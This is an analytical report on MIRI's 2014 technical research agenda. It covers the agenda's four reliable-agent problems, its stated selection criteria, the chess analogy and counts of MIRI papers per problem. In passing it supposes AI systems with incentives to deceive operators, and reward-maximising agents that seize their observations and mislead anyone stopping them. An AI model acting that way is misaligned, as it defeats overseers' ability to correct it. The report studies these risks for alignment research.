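# Why MIRI's 2014 technical agenda put decision theory and logical uncertainty beside world-model problems

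## MIRI, its 2014 research agenda and the terms it used

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded MIRI, the institute spent several years mainly explaining these risks by publishing for a general audience, trying to influence intellectuals and co-hosting a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to highly theoretical technical research. Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015 according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, oversaw the change.

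Two MIRI staff members, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, set out the plan for that research in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), which describes six areas where they thought theoretical work could begin at once. MIRI released the document on 23 December 2014. In its announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, MIRI also listed six supporting papers, one for each area, though not all of them were out yet. The paper on world-models followed on 22 January 2015, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). The completed packet also included an annotated bibliography of recent research, which appears with the other documents on the agenda's web page, MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

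Soares became MIRI's executive director at the start of June 2015 (Soares, in *I am Nate Soares AMA*). Within six months of the agenda, one of its two authors was running the organisation that was supposed to carry it out.

The web page carries the agenda's later title. In July 2016 MIRI explained that the overview would appear in a Springer anthology, *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey* (published in 2017), and that the new name would help distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning, which MIRI meant to pursue in parallel. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) kept the account of the four problems almost word for word, but moved their reasons for choosing the topics from the back of the document to the front and renamed its third part. The first version is therefore better evidence of what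 they believed in December 2014.

### Three parts, six topics

The agenda concerns systems that surpass the best human minds in practically every field. Soares and Fallenstein called such a system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they saw three challenges in building one. Its makers must create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specify beneficial goals formally, and ensure that the agent cooperates while they correct the mistakes in its first version.

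Soares and Fallenstein took up the reliability challenge first, under the heading "highly reliable agent designs", and opened with a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to evolve an oscillator circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on the board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. This could not have happened on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing, however extensive, is not enough for a system more capable than its designers. The designers also need an exact statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an understanding of why the system solves it. Most of what the agenda proposes under this heading is work on stating the problem, which can start now, whereas understanding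 why a system solves it has to wait until the system exists.

The part on error tolerance deals with "corrigibility", the property of accepting correction. A typical toy problem is to write preferences for an agent so that it shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. The remaining part was titled "The Value Learning Problem" in 2014 and "Value Specification" later. It covers ways for a system to learn what its operators want, since nobody can fully specify even a simple instruction such as "cure cancer without doing anything bad along the way".

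Four of the six topics belong to the part on reliable agents: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Soares and Fallenstein explained that this challenge gave rise to the largest number of questions on which people could already work. They did not rank the four by importance, but numbered them in a sentence and called them "candidate topics". World-models come first in that sentence but fifth of six in the announcement's list of supporting papers, behind corrigibility and the other three, so inferring a ranking from the order would require a reason to prefer one list.

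### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Two older models are the starting point, and the four problems are hard to state without them. Soares (2015) went through both models step by step in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*.

Ray Solomonoff published the older one in 1964. An environment puts out one bit per turn, a 0 or a 1, and an agent has to predict the next bit. To turn this into a well-defined problem one must settle what counts as an environment, how to score a prediction, and how much each environment should matter. Solomonoff admitted any computer program as an environment (formally, any Turing machine that writes to a tape and cannot go back over it). The score is the usual logarithmic one: each turn, the agent receives the logarithm of the probability that it had assigned to the bit that then appeared. Simple environments matter more. A program that takes *n* bits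 to write down has weight 2^(−*n*), so a 10-bit program outweighs a 13-bit program by eight to one. The agent's overall score is the weighted sum over all programs:

SI(A) = Σ 2^(−|M|) · S(A, M)

Here |M| is the length of program M in bits and S(A, M) is the total score of agent A when M produces the data.

The ideal solution is Solomonoff induction. The agent starts with every program at its weight and, after each bit, discards the programs that would have produced a different one. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the share of the remaining weight on programs that write a 1 next. Suppose the agent has seen 010101 and, for simplicity, that only two programs remain (in fact infinitely many do), the 10-bit one, which continues with 0, and the 13-bit one, which continues with 1. The agent then predicts a 0 with probability 8/9. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the bits come from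 any computable probability distribution, these predictions converge to the true probabilities. No computer can carry out the procedure, but it provides an exact standard for judging practical predictors.

Marcus Hutter added actions in 2000. In his version, the agent takes an action each turn and receives an observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a program that takes the list of actions so far and computes the next observation. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, keeps the same weighted set of programs and discards those that its observations contradict. It then computes the expected total reward of every possible sequence of its next *h* actions and takes the first action of the best sequence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned the underlying score into what they called a universal measure of intelligence. Its formula has the same form as the one above, with total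 reward in place of predictive accuracy.

Both models separate the agent from the world. Soares pictured this separation as a wall. In Solomonoff's model the wall has one slit that lets observations in, and in Hutter's it also has a second that lets actions out. Rob Bensinger, who wrote a series of posts on the subject, called reasoners that assume such a strict boundary "Cartesian", with Solomonoff induction as the standard example (Bensinger).

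Soares devised a small game to show what a model misses when it separates an agent from its environment. The agent faces a box with ten prizes. It can take one prize with the ordinary action P, or crack the box with action X and take all ten. Cracking the box requires reversing a hash, which takes a very large amount of computation. The box also has a thermometer, and if the agent's hardware gives off too much heat, the box destroys itself and the agent gets nothing, whichever action it chose.

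This box can't be written as one of Hutter's environments, because such an environment receives only the agent's actions. If two agents both perform X, one by a shortcut that takes little computation and the other by running its processor hot, the environment program gets the same input and has to return the same reward, but the real box would give the first agent ten prizes and the second none. Solomonoff's model has a similar problem, even though it involves no actions. His ideal predictor can model the world because it is larger than the world, with the true environment among the programs it contains. If it is restricted to programs that run for at most *t* steps per turn, the predictor itself still needs more than *t* steps per turn to check them all. Any world that contains this predictor therefore also runs for more than *t* steps per turn, so the predictor assigns probability zero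 to every world in which it exists.

### The four problems

An *embedded agent* is part of the world it reasons about, and processes in that world carry out its computations, as physical processes do for a brain or a chip. Soares and Fallenstein defined their four topics with such an agent in mind.

*Realistic world-models* covers two problems, which this report calls "world-model problems". *Naturalized induction* is the problem of doing for an agent embedded in its world what Solomonoff did for an agent separate from it. This means specifying which worlds could contain the agent, which of these count as simple, and how to score the agent's learning. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding what a goal refers to inside the agent's model of the world. Soares gives the example of an agent that should make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four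 other carbon atoms. If the agent's model is a long program that simulates quantum physics, somebody has to specify which features of that program represent carbon atoms.

*Decision theory* is an old branch of philosophy and economics, but the agenda uses the term for the question of which available action is best, given a description of a world, an agent inside it and some preferences. The obvious method is to consider what would happen if the agent took each action. But a deterministic agent will take only one of them, so the method requires *logical counterfactuals*, which suppose that a fixed procedure outputs something it does not in fact output. MIRI illustrated this with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's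 move fixed and recommends betrayal, even though the two moves cannot differ.

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Someone may have the complete plan of an intricate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes and still not know which chute, because working it out would take too long. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes a reasoner knows every logical consequence of each hypothesis. The problem is to describe how someone with limited computation should reason.

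*Vingean reflection* is named after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. An agent that designs a smarter successor cannot check in advance what the successor will do in every situation, because a successor it could predict that well would not be smarter. The agent therefore has to trust the successor on general grounds. This is difficult for an agent that relies on proofs if the successor reasons by the same rules, because Kurt Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong formal system, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

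### Four candidate explanations

Two things need explaining: why Soares and Fallenstein put these problems under one heading, and why later published work was spread so unevenly among them. They may have different explanations. Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that they judged tractable, uncrowded, specific to alignment and unsafe to delegate to machines, so they had already judged all four tractable before the later work began. If tractability also explains the unevenness, it must be because some of the topics were more tractable than others.

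The first candidate explanation is tractability, meaning that work went where concrete problems allowed quick progress. If so, early results should come before most of the effort. Someone proves a theorem or gets a toy model to run, and then colleagues join in and write more papers. On the world-model problems, there should be a few serious attempts that produced no firm result, after which researchers moved to other problems. If hardly anyone tried, that would count against tractability, because a researcher's guess that a problem is hard is weaker evidence than a series of failed attempts.

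The publishability explanation is that work got into print where a literature, an audience and suitable venues already existed. Philosophers had journals for decision theory and logicians had journals for probabilities over sentences, but few editors were looking for papers on how to find diamonds in a Turing machine that models the world. If this explanation is right, MIRI's staff may have spent plenty of time on world-models, and even learned something, and that work should appear in technical reports and forum posts. World-model problems should be much more underrepresented in journals and conference proceedings than in everything the researchers wrote.

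Perceived centrality is the idea that researchers chose the problems on which they thought the others depended. If that is right, they should have kept working hard on these problems even when results were scarce. They should also have called these problems priorities before the breakthroughs. A statement made afterwards is weak evidence, because a team that has just solved something has every reason to call it fundamental. Paper counts are the least useful test, because the problem that took most of the time could have produced few papers.

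A fourth, simpler explanation is that the researchers continued with what already interested them. If so, the pattern in the record should be visible before December 2014 and should shift when people join or leave, whatever the state of the problems. The references that Soares and Fallenstein gave provide some initial support. By 2014, a group that included Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had written a paper on cooperation between programs that read each other's source code, and Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had circulated a draft on self-modifying agents in 2013. But Peter de Blanc had written for the same institute in 2011 about what happens to an agent's goals when its model of the world changes, which is close to ontology identification. World-model problems had therefore received early attention too, so this explanation must also take into account who was still at MIRI to pursue each interest.

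## The reasons the agenda gave for choosing these problems

The agenda is useful evidence of motive because it predates most of the work that needs explaining. Soares and Fallenstein give their reasons in its last part, mostly as answers to a sceptical reader's likely questions. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* (2014), an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended that part to effective altruists, who often compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Two of the agenda's criteria, "tractable" and "uncrowded", resemble this scheme. The criteria may therefore have been written partly to persuade outsiders, and the two researchers could have settled on their topics in a less orderly way than the criteria suggest.

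### Four criteria

Soares and Fallenstein called a topic *tractable* if it contained concrete open problems on which people could make progress immediately. They thought that most of the work of aligning a real system could hardly begin without a working design for one. On the agenda's web page, they said they concentrated on basic concepts and theory because little was known about the design of such systems.

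A topic is *uncrowded* if it is not already heavily researched and ordinary AI research may not solve it anyway. Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification, the mathematical checking of programs against a specification, crucial for very reliable software. They left it out because an active community was already working on it.

A topic is *focused* if it yields tools for building aligned systems specifically, rather than intelligent systems in general. The worry is that somebody might learn enough to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which machines make themselves ever smarter, before anybody knows enough to align the result. Teams able to start one before then would have reasons to cut corners.

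The remaining criterion is that people cannot safely *delegate* the work to machines. Smarter-than-human systems may do much of the later research, so people should do the part they can't safely delegate. Corrigibility is the clearest example, since nobody should ask a system with incentives to deceive its operators to design a system without those incentives. People can delegate computer vision, by contrast, because almost any capable agent has a reason to improve its own vision, whatever its goals.

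Soares and Fallenstein stated that all four problems under the heading of reliable agents met their criteria, but they didn't check each problem separately, as the table does. "Argued" means they gave a reason specific to the problem, "partly" means they gave part of one, and "left open" means readers have to work out the reason themselves.

| Problem | Tractable | Uncrowded | Focused on alignment | Unsafe to delegate |
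|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Partly: precise questions, no results | Left open | Argued: an agent that only optimises its observations could be powerful but hardly aligned | Left open |
| Decision theory | Argued: recent results and a working program | Partly: a large literature, but no answer to this question | Argued: causal reasoning may be enough for power but not for alignment | Argued: too little knowledge even for an indirect approach |
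| Logical uncertainty | Argued: a restricted version to start from | Partly: many earlier authors, no satisfactory answer | Argued: heuristics may work for reasons nobody understands | Argued: together with decision theory |
| Vingean reflection | Argued: toy models with partial solutions | Left open | Partly: the effects of a self-improving system depend on it | Partly: the problem is itself about handing over to a smarter system |

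The entries on tractability matter most for what came later. For decision theory, Soares and Fallenstein could cite the paper on programs that read each other's source code, which came with a working implementation, and Wei Dai's "updateless decision theory", which they thought had opened up several tractable problems. For logical uncertainty, they had a simplified version of the problem, assigning probabilities to sentences of arithmetic, and several attempts to improve on. For Vingean reflection, they had toy models in formal logic, which recent work had begun to extend to probabilities. For world-models, they explained why Solomonoff's answers fail for an embedded agent and stated the remaining questions, but cited no partial solution.

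This is the agenda's best support for the tractability explanation, and it predates the uneven output. One would also expect it if researchers simply continued with what interested them, since a problem few people have worked on has few results to cite.

The imbalance doesn't appear in the space that each problem received. Soares and Fallenstein label their main open questions "technical problems", and each of the four topics in reliable agent design has exactly two. Of the fourteen in the document, eight concern reliable agents, three concern corrigibility and related work, and three concern value learning. That fits their remark that reliable agent design gave rise to the most tractable questions, but only because this part contains four topics. Corrigibility and value learning have more problems per topic.

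Decision theory doesn't fit the "uncrowded" criterion well. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that philosophers had studied it extensively, and they traced its history from Pascal through Abraham Wald in 1939 to David Lewis, Judea Pearl and many others. They argued that no existing method answers their question about logical counterfactuals. That's a fair point, but they judged program verification as a whole field, found it busy and left it out. Yet Vingean reflection is close to being a neglected question inside that field, since it asks how an agent could verify a successor smarter than itself, and they expected that such an agent might need something like formal verification. The criterion excludes decision theory if it applies to whole fields, but it excludes very little if it applies to individual questions, because most busy fields contain some question that nobody has answered.

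Logical uncertainty is also hard to call "uncrowded", since its literature goes back to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964. For the world-model problems of an embedded agent, however, Soares and Fallenstein cited little more than Bensinger's blog post, de Blanc's report and a paper that Soares had not yet released. A strict reading of the criterion would therefore favour world-models over decision theory. A long literature makes a topic easier to publish on but, by this criterion, less worth choosing, so if publishability did shape the record, it worked against one of the researchers' stated principles.

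Soares and Fallenstein argued that people did not yet know enough about decision theory even to delegate the problem to a machine. To delegate it, people would build a system that makes good enough decisions, use it only where they trust it, and have it develop a better theory, perhaps by working out how humans would have wanted it to decide. Soares and Fallenstein compared this with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. People can ask a machine for better and better approximations to that rule, but it would be hard to ask for "good ways to update probabilities" before anyone understood what the rule was.

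The agenda does not argue that world-model problems are unsafe to delegate, but other parts of the document readily supply the argument. An agent that maximises a reward defined by its observations has an incentive to seize control of those observations and to mislead anyone who tries to stop it. Such an agent is no more suitable for repairing its own goals than an incorrigible agent is for designing corrigibility. The gap in the table therefore reflects an argument that was left out, and is not good evidence that MIRI thought world-models safe to delegate.

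### The argument from computer chess

Soares and Fallenstein put these problems under one heading because, they argued, designers need an exact statement of a problem before they can trust a practical system to solve it. They defended this claim with the history of computer chess. The four criteria can't explain the grouping, because corrigibility and value learning were supposed to meet them too.

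In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. In Soares and Fallenstein's retelling, Poe compared it with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He argued that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the position, and even if the machine's own moves did, its opponent's would not. Poe concluded that no mere machine could play chess.

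Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a machine could, in principle, play chess. From the current position, the machine lists every legal move, then every reply to each, and continues until every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. The opponent's freedom to choose moves, which Poe thought made machine chess impossible, adds branches to this tree of positions. The machine evaluates the tree from the ends backwards. A position is worth as much as the best position reachable in one move if it is the machine's turn, and as much as the worst one for the machine if it is the opponent's. To cover the tree, the machine follows one line to its end, returns to the last choice and tries the next move there, a procedure known as backtracking.

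No computer can build the whole game tree, but practical programs can search part of it and estimate the value of the positions where they stop. The programmers know that these estimates should approximate the values a complete search would give, so they can define an error and look for its cause. They could not do this with only a definition of checkmate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar standard for general intelligence. They described Legg and Hutter's measure as the right type of thing, although it relied on a number of simplifying assumptions.

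In a discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda* on the forum LessWrong, Soares (2014) connected the chess argument directly to the choice of problems. A commenter, Mark Friedenbach, objected that AIXI already describes general intelligence with unlimited computing power. Soares disagreed, because even with unlimited computing power AIXI leaves open the questions of logical uncertainty, counterfactual reasoning and naturalized induction. On this account, the heading covers the problems left unsolved by the best idealized agent anyone had described. Soares listed naturalized induction, a world-model problem, alongside the other two and did not put any of them first.

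The chess example supports the idea that an ideal nobody can run may still clear up a confusion and provide a standard. It is weaker evidence that the ideal has to come first. In the same discussion, Soares granted that a genetic algorithm could probably produce a very strong chess program without anyone using the theory, and that people could probably reach general intelligence by "adding more gears". He doubted that this was the shortest or safest way. This fits the agenda, which is about justified confidence rather than raw ability. But chess is a poor test of a claim about confidence, because programmers can measure a chess program's strength by letting it play, and the agenda assumes that such testing will not be enough.

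Other readers objected that theory and practice have to develop together. One gave the example of bridges and aircraft, which engineers needed experiments to build even though they knew the basic physics. Soares agreed that experiments are necessary before and after the theory, but he thought existing designs for general intelligence were too unlike an actual general intelligence for safety work on them to be much use later.

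Friedenbach objected more fundamentally that there may be no ideal to find. He described the brain as a large network of learned heuristics whose behaviour drifts over time, so the function it approximates keeps changing. If intelligence is like that, it has no counterpart to the full game tree. Soares asked what the heuristics are for, and argued that a solution with unlimited computing power must be easier to find than a practical one, so anyone with a practical design should be able to describe the unlimited version. This argument is persuasive against someone who claims to understand the design, but less so against someone who arrived at a working system by trial and error. They could run the system on a bigger computer, but that wouldn't explain why it works or what it approximates.

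Chess is also simpler than the four problems in ways that affect the argument. The player is outside the board, and a program with unlimited computing power could play perfectly. With logical uncertainty, limited computation is itself the problem, since someone who could finish every calculation would know which chute the ball comes out of. Soares and Fallenstein instead used as their ideal a probability distribution over complete and consistent theories of logic that a limited reasoner could gradually approach. However, they also reported that Hutter and colleagues had defined a desirable distribution in 2013, and that Will Sawin and Abram Demski had shown in the same year that no computation can approximate it.

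Naturalized induction has a related difficulty. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so giving it unlimited computing power would change the problem. Decision theory suits Shannon's method better. Logical counterfactuals remain unclear even with a complete description of the world and unlimited computation, so researchers can look for the ideal answer first and approximate it later. Soares and Fallenstein did not draw this distinction. If it is right, their preferred method gave decision theory an advantage over world-models from the start.

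### Why decision theory and logical uncertainty?

In section 5.3 of the 2014 version, Soares and Fallenstein asked why so much of the agenda concerned topics such as decision theory and logical uncertainty, when one might expect alignment research to concentrate on constraining AI systems or teaching them values. They noted that some people thought the agenda sounded like generic AI theory.

MIRI conceded that the work could help people build any intelligent system. A full account of naturalized induction could show what an embedded agent should believe before it has seen any evidence, a theory of logical uncertainty could help explain intelligence more broadly, and an ideal decision theory could give real agents something to approximate. But MIRI expected the work to make aligned systems in particular "drastically easier" to design. It repeated the chess argument and added the converse,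 that people who evaluate a system of heuristics before formalizing what the heuristics are for have to rely on intuition, which is prone to bias and overconfidence.

MIRI also argued that a better decision theory might never be developed by default. It thought standard causal reasoning might be good enough to build a smarter-than-human system, even though such reasoning gives wrong answers in some situations. The builders would then have no pressing need for a better theory, but the system could systematically act in undesirable ways even if its goals were right.

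The agenda's example is the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, followed by the question of what should happen if the other program makes the same move only 98% of the time. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 3 and the victim 0. If the agent can count on a 98% match whichever move it makes, cooperation yields 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 points on average, and betrayal yields 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04. Causal reasoning still recommends betrayal, because betrayal earns one more point whatever the other program does.

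In this example the agent does badly by its own standards, which looks like a lack of competence that ordinary developers also have reason to correct. If the loss were large and frequent, they would probably notice it, and the problem would be neither neglected nor specific to alignment. The argument therefore needs a flaw that is mild enough to leave a system smarter than people but serious enough to matter to them. Such a flaw is possible, because if a system pursues human goals, people lose whatever it loses, and a single bad decision against a rival who can predict the system might be very harmful. But Soares and Fallenstein gave no worked case of this kind, so their claim remains a plausible conjecture.

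The agenda's answer explains why idealized theory is worth having, but not why theory about decisions and logic should take precedence over theory about values. Section 5.3 does not answer the question about constraint, although the agenda argues elsewhere that it may be quite difficult to restrict what a superintelligent agent can do. The answer also gives no reason to prefer decision theory or logical uncertainty to world-models, since the same paragraph gives naturalized induction as another example of useful theory. It is a little odd that the agenda singled out two topics that had no larger share of the stated problems than the other two. Perhaps outsiders already associated those topics with MIRI.

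### What changed in the later version

The version published in 2017 has the same four criteria in a section called "Why These Problems?", but puts delegation last instead of first. Soares and Fallenstein kept the comparison with Bayesian inference but dropped the discussion of letting a system with "good enough" decisions improve its own decision theory. That discussion had been their only argument against delegation that mentioned decision theory and logical uncertainty. Readers of the later version have to work out the argument for these two problems from the general principle, as they already had to for world-models.

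Section 5.3 became "Toward a Formal Understanding of the Problem". Soares and Fallenstein dropped the question of why so much of the agenda concerned decision theory and logical uncertainty, but acknowledged that "a more intuitive set of alignment problems" might emphasise constraint or value learning. They also briefly assessed the topics against their own criteria. They wrote that the problems were "certainly not very crowded" and that progress seemed possible in the near future, though it was less clear whether anyone could solve them fully. Because this assessment covers all the topics collectively, it does not resolve the difficulty about decision theory.

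MIRI softened several claims when it revised the agenda. It changed "drastically easier" to "markedly easier", and in the passage on default development it now called causal reasoning "suboptimal" instead of "unsatisfactory", though it kept "unsatisfactory" in the account of decision theory. In 2014 MIRI had written that the theory must come first in safety-critical applications, and it now wrote that "certain theoretical insights" must. It kept the chess argument in the part on reliable agents but cut the repetition in section 5.3, along with the warning about bias and overconfidence. It also shortened its answer to the worry that the work might prove irrelevant, now calling this an inevitable risk of starting early and a smaller one than failing to prepare.

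In the new introduction, by contrast, MIRI sharpened its claim about causal reasoning by stating that aligned systems have theoretical prerequisites "over and above" those of misaligned ones. It also changed its stated aim from understanding the problems of a system "embedded within reality" to understanding those of "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system". This replaced a description that fit the world-model problems especially well with one that fits every topic equally.

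None of these revisions adds a reason for working on decision theory before world-models. Most of the research that the imagined critic had asked for went into the parallel machine-learning agenda. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas and concentrated on how to specify the right objectives for a learning system and how to prevent unintended behaviour when those objectives don't quite match what the designers meant.

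## How many papers each problem received, and where they appeared

In its review of 2015, the year after the agenda, MIRI (2016) listed eight papers under "Logical Uncertainty and Naturalized Induction", two under decision theory and two under Vingean reflection, along with four sets of unpublished results.

The largest group has eight papers and combines two problems that the agenda kept apart, logical uncertainty and world-models. Four of the papers deal only with logical uncertainty. One of these is the agenda's supporting paper on the topic, and the other three, by Scott Garrabrant and co-authors, are on ways to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims. Two papers deal with world-models: Soares's report, and *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, in which Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor adapted the two older models. The other two are on *reflective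 oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano used these oracles as a foundation for game theory. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used them to solve the "grain of truth problem", which concerns players who must learn to predict one another.

It is hard to say which problem the oracle papers belong to. MIRI called the oracles a significant result in logical uncertainty, but also a step in the right direction for naturalized induction, because they need no special boundary between agent and environment. It added that they gave game theory its first complete decision-theoretic foundation, and Soares and Fallenstein had noted in the agenda that their question about the best available action covers game theory too. The ranking for 2015 depends on where these two papers go:

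| Oracle papers assigned to | Logical uncertainty | World-models | Decision theory | Vingean reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logical uncertainty | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| World-models | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Logical uncertainty has the most papers, or ties for the most, however one classifies the oracle papers. Decision theory has more papers than world-models only if the oracle papers count as decision theory, and fewer if they count as world-models.

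Only one of the twelve papers, Soares's report, deals directly with ontology identification, and it also covers the other world-model problem. MIRI's review lists "naturalized induction" as a part of reliable agent design where the agenda had "realistic world models", so it has no heading for work on ontology identification, such as finding diamonds in a model of physics.

The publication dates also don't always show when the research was done. By MIRI's own sorting, five of the twelve papers rest on work from before 2015, and five more contain 2015 research that came out in 2016 or was still forthcoming. Only two, one on world-models and one on Vingean reflection, contain research that MIRI both did and published in 2015. Some delays were longer. MIRI released Will Sawin and Abram Demski's July 2013 report on logical uncertainty almost a year and a half after they wrote it, around the time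 of the agenda.

### A count up to 2020

MIRI's list of all its publications allows a longer count, although it doesn't label papers by problem. The table below counts every entry under "Articles" that addresses at least one of the four problems, including brief technical notes as well as journal articles. Each paper counts once, in the year MIRI listed it under, however many versions it had. The full and abridged editions of *Logical Induction* have separate entries but count as one paper. The table excludes the agenda, the annotated bibliography, tutorials, and papers on corrigibility, human values, forecasting or strategy. Papers that MIRI assigned to a single problem in a yearly review stay under that problem. The rest are sorted by subject, and those that fit two or more problems about equally have their own row.

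| Problem | Up to 2014 | 2015–2016 | 2017–2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-models | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Logical uncertainty | 3 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Vingean reflection | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| More than one problem | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| All | 23 | 14 | 6 | 43 |

Decision theory received more published papers than world-models, ten to three, but Vingean reflection received the most of the four problems. Logical uncertainty also received ten papers over the whole period, and it received more than decision theory after the agenda, seven to five.

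The main doubt about the gap between decision theory and world-models comes from the eight papers in the mixed row, six of which are arguably about world-models. These six are the two oracle papers, a 2009 paper by de Blanc on expected utility for universal agents, *Botworld 1.1* (a simulated world for studying agents that are part of it), Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) by Demski and Garrabrant. *Embedded Agency* is an informal survey of why it is hard to formalize good reasoning for embedded agents, including agents whose own parts may work against each other. It covers all four problems, so any single label would be wrong.

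If all six doubtful papers were assigned to world-models, decision theory would still lead over the whole period, by ten papers to nine. Among papers published after the agenda, world-models would lead by six to five. Nobody would seriously assign every doubtful paper this way, but the difference after 2014 is small enough for classification to reverse it.

Counting duplicates once would also lower the totals for decision theory and logical uncertainty slightly, to nine each. In decision theory, the same six people wrote both *Robust Cooperation on the Prisoner's Dilemma* and *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* in 2014, on the same kind of game between programs that can read each other's source code. In logical uncertainty, the same five people wrote *Logical Induction* in 2016 and presented its criterion at a conference in 2017 under another title.

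The boundaries between periods are somewhat arbitrary. MIRI's list dates *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, one of the agenda's supporting papers, to 2015, but MIRI released it as a technical report in 2014. Stopping at 2020 leaves out *Cartesian Frames* (2021), in which Garrabrant and two co-authors studied ways of dividing a world into an agent and its environment. That paper could reasonably be counted under the world-model problems.

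The result for Vingean reflection is the least expected. MIRI produced ten papers on it before the agenda and two afterwards, both in 2015. Of the ten, five were technical reports, two were brief technical notes, one was a draft, one was a working paper, and one appeared in conference proceedings. Counting these equally with *Logical Induction*, which MIRI (2017) called possibly its most significant technical result to date, distorts the comparison. But the drop is too large to be explained by the length of the papers alone. It is evidence against the idea that the researchers simply continued with what already interested them, which predicts that the favourite topic of 2013 and 2014 would still be prominent in 2016.

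Much of the rise in papers on logical uncertainty came from Garrabrant, who was an author of five of the seven papers after the agenda and none of the three before it. With numbers this small, one productive researcher can change the ranking, so a difference of two or three papers is weak evidence of how important MIRI considered each problem.

### The literature that existed by 2014

The publishability explanation depends on how much people had already written about each problem. The agenda's references give a rough measure of this. Soares and Fallenstein cited six works when discussing world-models, ten for decision theory, ten for logical uncertainty and eleven for Vingean reflection, not counting each topic's own supporting paper.

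These totals are fairly even, but MIRI's share of the works varies. Only one of the ten works on decision theory and two of the ten on logical uncertainty are on MIRI's publication list. Most of the others are by philosophers, logicians, statisticians and computer scientists, on recognised questions in their own fields. Six of the eleven works on Vingean reflection are MIRI's own. The other five are background: Gödel and his co-authors on incompleteness, Vinge's essay, a paper on reasoning backwards through games, and documents from the American and British defence ministries on high-reliability software.

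World-models had neither kind of support. Only two of the six works, the pieces by Bensinger and de Blanc, dealt with the world-model problems themselves. The other four are the three papers by Solomonoff, Hutter, and Legg and Hutter, and Nick Bostrom's general book *Superintelligence*.

Soares's annotated bibliography, which MIRI (2015) released on 5 February 2015, uses the same topics. It's less useful for measuring how much had been written on each one, because Soares compiled "some recent research" and listed each topic's references in the order a newcomer should read them. A long list may only mean that a subject is hard to learn. The agenda's references are also selective, and they certainly understate the amount of work on decision theory.

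Before the agenda, MIRI wrote most about Vingean reflection, where it was largely building on its own drafts. If existing literature had determined what MIRI wrote about, decision theory and logical uncertainty should have received the most papers. Outside literature may still have influenced which papers went to journals and conferences.

### Where the papers appeared

Each of the 43 papers appears below under the most formal venue MIRI lists for it, so a paper first released as a report and later published in a journal counts only as a journal article. Papers that appeared in abridged form at a conference count as conference papers.

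| Problem | Report, draft or preprint only | Workshop | AI conference | Logic or theory conference | Logic or computer science journal | Philosophy journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-models | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision theory | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Logical uncertainty | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vingean reflection | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| More than one problem | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
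| All | 31 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Almost three-quarters of the papers appeared only as reports, drafts or preprints. MIRI could post a technical report on its website without an editor's approval, so the lack of a suitable journal can't have prevented it from publishing on world-models in this form. It published two such papers in the whole period.

Three of the 35 papers assigned to a single problem are about world-models (about 9%), as is one of the ten that reached a workshop, conference or journal (10%). If the publishability explanation were right, world-models should be much scarcer in journals and proceedings than in MIRI's output as a whole. These percentages don't support the explanation, but they don't refute it either, because one paper more or less would change them a great deal.

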